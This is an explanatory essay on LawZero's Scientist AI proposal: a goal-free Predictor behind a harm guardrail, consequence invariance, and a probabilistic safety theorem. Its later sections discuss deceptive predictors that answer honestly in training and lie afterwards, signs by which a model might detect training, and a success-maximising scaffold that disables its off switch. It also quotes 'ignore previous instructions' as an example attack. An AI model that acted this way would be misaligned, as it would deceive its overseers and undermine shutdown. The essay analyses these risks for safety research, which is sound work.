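The system keeps several hypotheses as a precaution. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 90 percent predicts that an action is harmless, and another with the remaining 10 percent predicts that it is fatal. Relying only on the more probable theory would miss the danger, while averaging over both puts the risk of death at 10 percent.

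In *AI Scientists*, Bengio had already suggested limiting AI to systems that propose scientific theories, have no goals and do not act in the world. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by Bengio and a dozen colleagues, proposed such a system as the alternative to the general-purpose agents that AI companies are building. The design combined a world model that generates theories to explain data with an inference machine that answers questions, and both were meant to account for their own uncertainty.

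*The Scientist AI*, a February 2026 overview from LawZero by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, breaks agency down into affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence, and argues that removing any one of them greatly reduces the danger. The design is meant to keep the intelligence and restrict the other two. A generator proposes hypotheses and arguments, and a neutral estimator assigns the probabilities. The generator may be biased or even misleading, provided the estimator assesses its arguments fairly, much as a judge can learn from a partisan lawyer.

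*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, July 2026) gives the most detailed version of Scientist AI. It renames the estimator the Predictor and the generator the Explainer, and adds a theorem about how likely training is to go wrong.

### Separating what is true from what somebody said

People write to persuade, to entertain and to get what they want. A model trained to continue their text may learn to imitate their drives, including self-preservation. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites an Anthropic finding that training on text about undesirable AI behaviour makes models more likely to behave that way.

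Bengio and colleagues' remedy is contextualisation, in which an automated process would turn every piece of training data into one of two kinds of record. A factual observation is a direct measurement, the output of a program or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records that a source said something at a particular time and place. For example, "The Earth is constantly accelerating upward" is false, but it is true that the Flat Earth Society's website said so in 2025. If the internet filled up with such claims, an ordinary language model would tend to repeat them, but Fornasiere and colleagues argue that a model trained on contextualised data would only learn more about the people who make them.

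The truth of each claim then becomes a latent variable that the model has to infer. Suppose a drug has a 10 percent chance of working. An advertiser would praise it 90 percent of the time whether it worked or not, so an advertisement leaves the probability at 10 percent. A careful laboratory would report success 80 percent of the time if the drug worked and 5 percent if it did not, so a report of success raises the probability to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.045) = 0.64, or 64 percent. Users would ask the system whether the drug works, rather than what somebody would say about it.

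### The Predictor, the Explainer and the guardrail

The Predictor is a neural network that takes a context x and a statement y and returns a probability, Q(y | x). Given the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030", for example, it might return 0.05. Its target is the Bayesian posterior given the whole dataset. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest if its answers approximate this posterior and are not influenced by any preference about their effects. An honest predictor can still be wrong, because the data may be insufficient or misleading.

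Some questions need more computation than one pass through a network. The Explainer proposes statements that bear on the question, the Predictor estimates how likely they are, and the system averages over the possibilities. If the question is whether a bridge will fail, the Explainer might propose "the steel has corroded". If the Predictor estimates the probability of corrosion at 0.2, and the probability of failure at 0.5 with corrosion and 0.01 without it, the answer is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 0.108. Users can read the proposed statements and check the reasoning.

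The Explainer has a similar role to GFlowNets in the earlier research, though the design does not specify which algorithm should train it. The one firm requirement is that whenever the data contain "A wrote x", the Explainer must include "x is true" among the possible explanations. Training then forces the Predictor to estimate the probability that x is true, even in fields with few verified facts.

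Ordinary program code, called the scaffold, controls which answers the system releases. It queries the Predictor for the probability of a specified harm with and without the answer's release, converts both to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and withholds the answer if release would raise the log-odds by a threshold amount or more. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55 percent chance that the steps would work and a 30 percent chance of harm if the scaffold releases that answer. If the chance of harm without an answer were 0.1 percent, releasing it would raise the log-odds by 6.1, far above any sensible threshold. The scaffold therefore does implement a preference about the world, but a person has written that preference where others can inspect it.

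### A loss that outcomes cannot change

Minimising a training loss does not give the Predictor a goal of its own, because the loss compares its answers with a fixed set of records. No answer can change whether it rained in Montreal last year, so a predictor cannot lower this loss by influencing the weather.

That changes if developers score forecasts against events that the forecasts affect. Suppose a widely read system forecasts whether a bank will fail. If it announces 5 percent, depositors stay calm and the bank has a 5 percent chance of failing. If it announces 99 percent, depositors withdraw their money and the bank has a 99 percent chance of failing. Both forecasts are calibrated, but the average log loss is 0.199 for the 5 percent forecast and only 0.056 for the 99 percent forecast, because the outcome is closer to certain. Training on the outcomes would therefore favour predictors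 whose forecasts cause banks to fail, even though the developers never intended this.

Consequence invariance, a rule proposed by Bengio and colleagues, is meant to prevent this. The real, predicted or desired effects of a predictor's answers may not influence the loss, the updates or the choice between saved versions of the model. The rule covers predicted effects because a capable model could anticipate how a biased answer would reduce its later errors. *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (Bengio, 2025) gives the example of a model whose forecasts persuade engineers to give it more computing power. The rule also forbids some ordinary engineering practices, such as releasing several versions and keeping the one whose forecasts came true most often.

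A language model's initial training on a fixed body of text comes close to meeting this rule. Fornasiere and colleagues accept that such a model has no goals when it only predicts text, but say it can easily acquire them through later reinforcement learning or the way people deploy it. Consequence invariance mostly rules out that later training, and contextualisation deals with imitation.

Fornasiere and colleagues use "preference" to cover more than preferences about how the world turns out. If it rains on 30 percent of days, a classifier minimises the standard log loss by predicting a 0.30 chance of rain. If its designer counts errors on rainy days twice, the best prediction becomes 0.6/(0.6 + 0.7) = 0.46, and they call this a preference. It is a bias, and a bad one in a guardrail, but with fixed data the classifier still can't lower its loss by making rain more likely.

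### Forecasting the effects of a forecast

A useful predictor has to know that people will react to it. Critics of the earlier proposals doubted that a system could predict the world well while ignoring its own place in it. The 2026 design doesn't ask it to. It treats the release of an answer as an intervention, and asks the Predictor questions such as "how likely is the bank to fail if the system announces 5 percent?" An announcement q is self-consistent if

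q = Q(y | x, the system announces q).

In the bank example, announcements of 5 percent and 99 percent are both self-consistent. The scaffold chooses between them by a stated rule, such as picking the one with less predicted harm, which here is 5 percent. If no announcement is self-consistent, the scaffold can look for one that comes close.

This removes the incentive to ruin the bank, but only if the Predictor answers the hypothetical questions correctly, which Fornasiere and colleagues call an open problem. A new system has no record of how people respond to its forecasts, so Bengio and colleagues suggest creating small artificial situations to supply some examples.

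They also define consequence invariance mathematically, using rearrangements of possible futures that leave the past and all prior probabilities unchanged. A training process is consequence-invariant if applying any such rearrangement to the predictor both before and after an update never changes the probability of that update. They prove that these rearrangements do not affect the Bayesian posterior itself.

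In the paper's example, a number starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 at each step. The system announces the probability of an upward move, and any value it announces between 1/4 and 3/4 becomes the true probability. A predictor that steers the number towards 5 announces 3/4 whenever the number is below 5, including at 3 and at −3. A world with up and down swapped is equally probable beforehand. A predictor that is invariant under this swap and announces 3/4 at −3 must therefore announce 1/4 at 3, so it cannot steer towards 5. It can still steer towards 0, because swapping up and down leaves that behaviour unchanged.

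The protection depends on how many such symmetries a real situation has, which Bengio and colleagues do not analyse. For example, shutting a system down and giving it a data centre are not obviously symmetric. The definition also applies to training, because an imperfect predictor will almost certainly violate the symmetry somewhere.

### The safety theorem

Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. In his 2025 talk, Bengio used the game of Go to argue that this is very unlikely. If only one move in a hundred is good enough and a game takes a hundred moves, random play wins with probability 0.01^100, or 10^(−200). Achieving a difficult goal likewise takes many well-chosen actions, so only an extremely small fraction of all possible predictors would do it.

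However, rarity alone proves little about what training will find. Good weather forecasters are also extremely rare among random networks, but training finds them because it reduces the loss. The 2026 theorem addresses this by comparing only predictors with about the same loss.

It first fixes a harm H, such as the system escaping human oversight. A predictor counts as dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of H by more than a set limit, compared with never answering at all. The honest posterior is the judge of this, so a danger that the data give no hint of does not count. The theorem is

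P(the predictor is dangerous at step t) ≤ C · R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when randomly initialised predictors are sorted into narrow bands by their loss. C is the largest factor by which training increases the dangerous share in any band at any step. The dangerous share within each band is therefore at most C · R, and so is the average over all bands, which is the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor. If R is at most one in a billion and C is at most a thousand, that probability is at most one in a million.

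The theorem is correct and, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge, follows by algebra alone if C exists. The safety case therefore depends on whether C · R is small, and nobody can compute C or R directly.

For R, the argument is that serious harm requires many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and H is severe harm to 100 users. Harming each user requires the Predictor to wrongly clear 100 risky exchanges, so H requires 10,000 errors. If one predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the share of dangerous predictors is 0.01^10,000, or 10^(−20,000).

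The paper presents this figure as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. Independence is a poor assumption here because the same weights produce all 10,000 answers. If one predictor in a million has a single fault that makes it underrate slow psychological harm in every conversation, then R is at least one in a million. A related caveat in an appendix is that the estimate can collapse if the harmful errors lie in directions where the loss hardly changes.

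The argument about C is that nothing in training points towards harm, so dangerous predictors can become more common only through accidental correlations. Researchers could test this by checking whether gradients, or other quantities that steer training, can be used to identify the dangerous predictors among those with equal loss. They could also search a narrow band for dangerous predictors. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not prove it.

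Readers who doubt these assumptions can use a simpler result. With unlimited computation the Predictor approaches the honest posterior, and if the posterior is safe behind the guardrail, the Predictor becomes safe too. This result gives no assurance about any predictor after finite training. It also requires that small risks do not add up. With a threshold of 0.1 per answer, a hundred answers that each add 0.09 to the log-odds could together raise a one-in-a-million risk to about 0.8 percent.

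The guarantee does not cover honest mistakes, deliberate misuse, adversarial questions, interactions between several Predictors, or a dataset designed to produce harmful answers. It also does not help designers choose H. Bengio and colleagues remark that defining harm well enough to withstand strong optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

### Could an agent arise inside the predictor?

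Training a network to predict can teach it to plan. It will predict chess games better if it can work out good moves, and politics better if it can work out what a schemer would do. AI safety researchers worry that this internal planning process could acquire goals of its own, answer honestly during training and lie afterwards.

Bengio and colleagues reply that a system can model an agent without being one. If the evidence suggested a malicious agent was at work, an honest Predictor would report a high risk and the guardrail would block the answer. An agent hidden in the network's weights would have to leave traces in the Explainer's arguments or make coordinated errors on safety questions. Such errors raise the loss and, by the argument about R, should be rare. The Predictor also keeps no memory between questions, which makes long-term schemes harder to carry out.

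The training loss may be a weak defence against deceptive answers. If a predictor gives one deceptive answer in a million and each adds 5 nats to the loss, its average loss rises by only 0.000005 nats. The design therefore reserves a share of the training for safety questions, so that deceptive answers to them raise the average loss more. The lack of memory is not a complete defence either, because a single network can follow the same policy in every answer without access to the others.

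Lack of memory does prevent a predictor whose output depends only on the question from answering honestly in training and lying in reply to the identical question later. To do that, it would need some sign that the situation had changed. Experiments on LawZero's research page show where a sign might come from. Researchers disturbed the internal activity of open-weight language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, either by switching off parts of it, as developers sometimes do during training, or by adding random noise. The models could tell which sentence had been disturbed, often with perfect accuracy, and could learn from examples to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance. The researchers discuss whether a model could use this ability to recognise that it is in training. These were ordinary language models, and the experiments did not show any of them scheming, but the results are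 evidence against assuming that a network can learn about its situation only from the text of a question.

### Hidden knowledge and shifting meanings

Even a predictor without goals might not output what it has inferred. Getting a model to do so is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or ELK. People can only supply training answers they can check, so a model may learn to output what people would believe. In *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, a forum discussion of an earlier version of the proposal, one commenter objected that the idea does not bypass this problem and "has to face the difficulty head on".

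Bengio agrees that he has not solved this problem, and aims for a weaker guarantee. He treats the Predictor as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown". He argues that, with enough data and computation, it may answer "unknown" to questions it could answer, but its "true" and "false" answers will be right. Future harm is uncertain, so one asks instead whether its probability lies in a given range, such as 0.90 to 0.95. Given the data, that statement is either true or false. A guardrail can then allow an action only when the Predictor answers "true" to the statement that the risk is low. This is a sensible use of a one-sided guarantee, though the guarantee holds only in the limit of unlimited data and computation.

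It also assumes that "harm" has the same meaning in the Predictor as it does for people. When asked at the talk what was most likely to prove difficult, Bengio said that the meanings of latent statements might drift during training. He had arguments against this but could not rule it out, and he suggested tests that compare the Predictor's use of language with that of a normal language model. The 2026 paper argues that a wrong meaning should fit the data badly, because the same words occur in translations, measurements, contradictions and many people's claims. It labels this an assumption for experiments to check.

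Contextualisation is at an even earlier stage, since Bengio and colleagues specify what it must achieve but give no algorithm. Treating most records as somebody's claim limits the damage from lies and planted data. It also protects against some attacks on today's chatbots, because "ignore previous instructions" becomes a record that somebody wrote those words. However, verified facts will be scarce outside mathematics and science, so the Predictor must learn from those fields how to answer factual questions about everything else. Records can also be sorted wrongly, and a false statement entered as a fact misleads the Predictor more than one entered as a claim.

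### Goals that return through the surrounding code

*Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, argues that a harmless predictor can still give dangerous advice. If asked how to cure cancer, it might describe steps that include building an AI agent to do the work. The guardrail is supposed to catch such answers, so the strength of this objection depends on how well the guardrail predicts long chains of consequences.

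The post also argues that nobody can learn what causes what by observation alone, and that laboratories whose AI explores the world will stay ahead. A commenter replied that some causal assumptions are easily available, such as that causes come before effects and that people usually describe causes correctly. A better reply to the point about learning is that the training data include the results of past experiments, and a randomised trial is informative about causes no matter who ran it. The argument about competition is harder to answer. A system that can choose its next experiment will often learn faster, whereas Fornasiere and colleagues want theirs to average over two equally good theories without seeking the experiment that would decide between them. People or other programs would have to choose the experiments.

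Bengio told Rob Wiblin, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded on 16 April 2026, that the Predictor can become a capable agent with the same kind of guarantees. One can use it to estimate how likely an action is to achieve the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. He said that a modified form of training, based on the same kind of mathematics, would extend the guarantees to the agent.

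The first step is clearly possible, but it brings back the problem that the Predictor was designed to avoid. A scaffold that always takes the action most likely to succeed is an expected utility maximiser, even though the Predictor has no stake in the result. The scaffold therefore has the same reason as Omohundro's chess robot to avoid being switched off, and it will disable its off switch whenever that raises the chance of success, unless the guardrail blocks the plan.

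Byrnes's point that planning selects for mistakes applies to the guardrail too. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 candidate plans are harmful, and each of these is more likely to succeed than any safe plan. The guardrail clears all the safe plans, but also 1 percent of the harmful ones, which is ten plans. A scaffold that maximises success will always choose one of those ten, while one that picks at random from the cleared plans will choose a harmful one about 0.1 percent of the time. An agent built on an honest Predictor therefore still needs a limit on how hard it optimises, or a guardrail that makes almost no errors on the plans that score best.

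The July 2026 paper does not prove Bengio's claim about agents, which may be right but is so far a research plan. The paper leaves the safety of agentic scaffolds to later work, and warns that its analysis would not cover a Predictor trained on feedback from its own actions.

### What LawZero has built

LawZero has published no measurements of a trained Scientist AI. The 2026 paper contains no experiments, and the experimental results on LawZero's research page in late November 2026 came from existing open-weight models. On 27 July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA to train and test core parts of the system at scale.

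Its immediate aim is a guardrail for other companies' models. In The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, a member of the team says a completely new model would come "maybe at the end". According to TRT World's *Scientist launches AI to detect rogue systems attempting to deceive humans*, Bengio told reporters at the launch that the guardrail must be at least as smart as the agent it monitors.

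Training the Predictor could be expensive because the theory does not allow it to start from an existing language model, which has already learned to imitate people. Experiments that do start from one could still test parts of the approach. According to Wiblin's summary of the interview, LawZero has about $35 million in philanthropic funding, while a model at the scale of the leading ones costs billions. The summary also mentions critics who fear that the Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026) reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.
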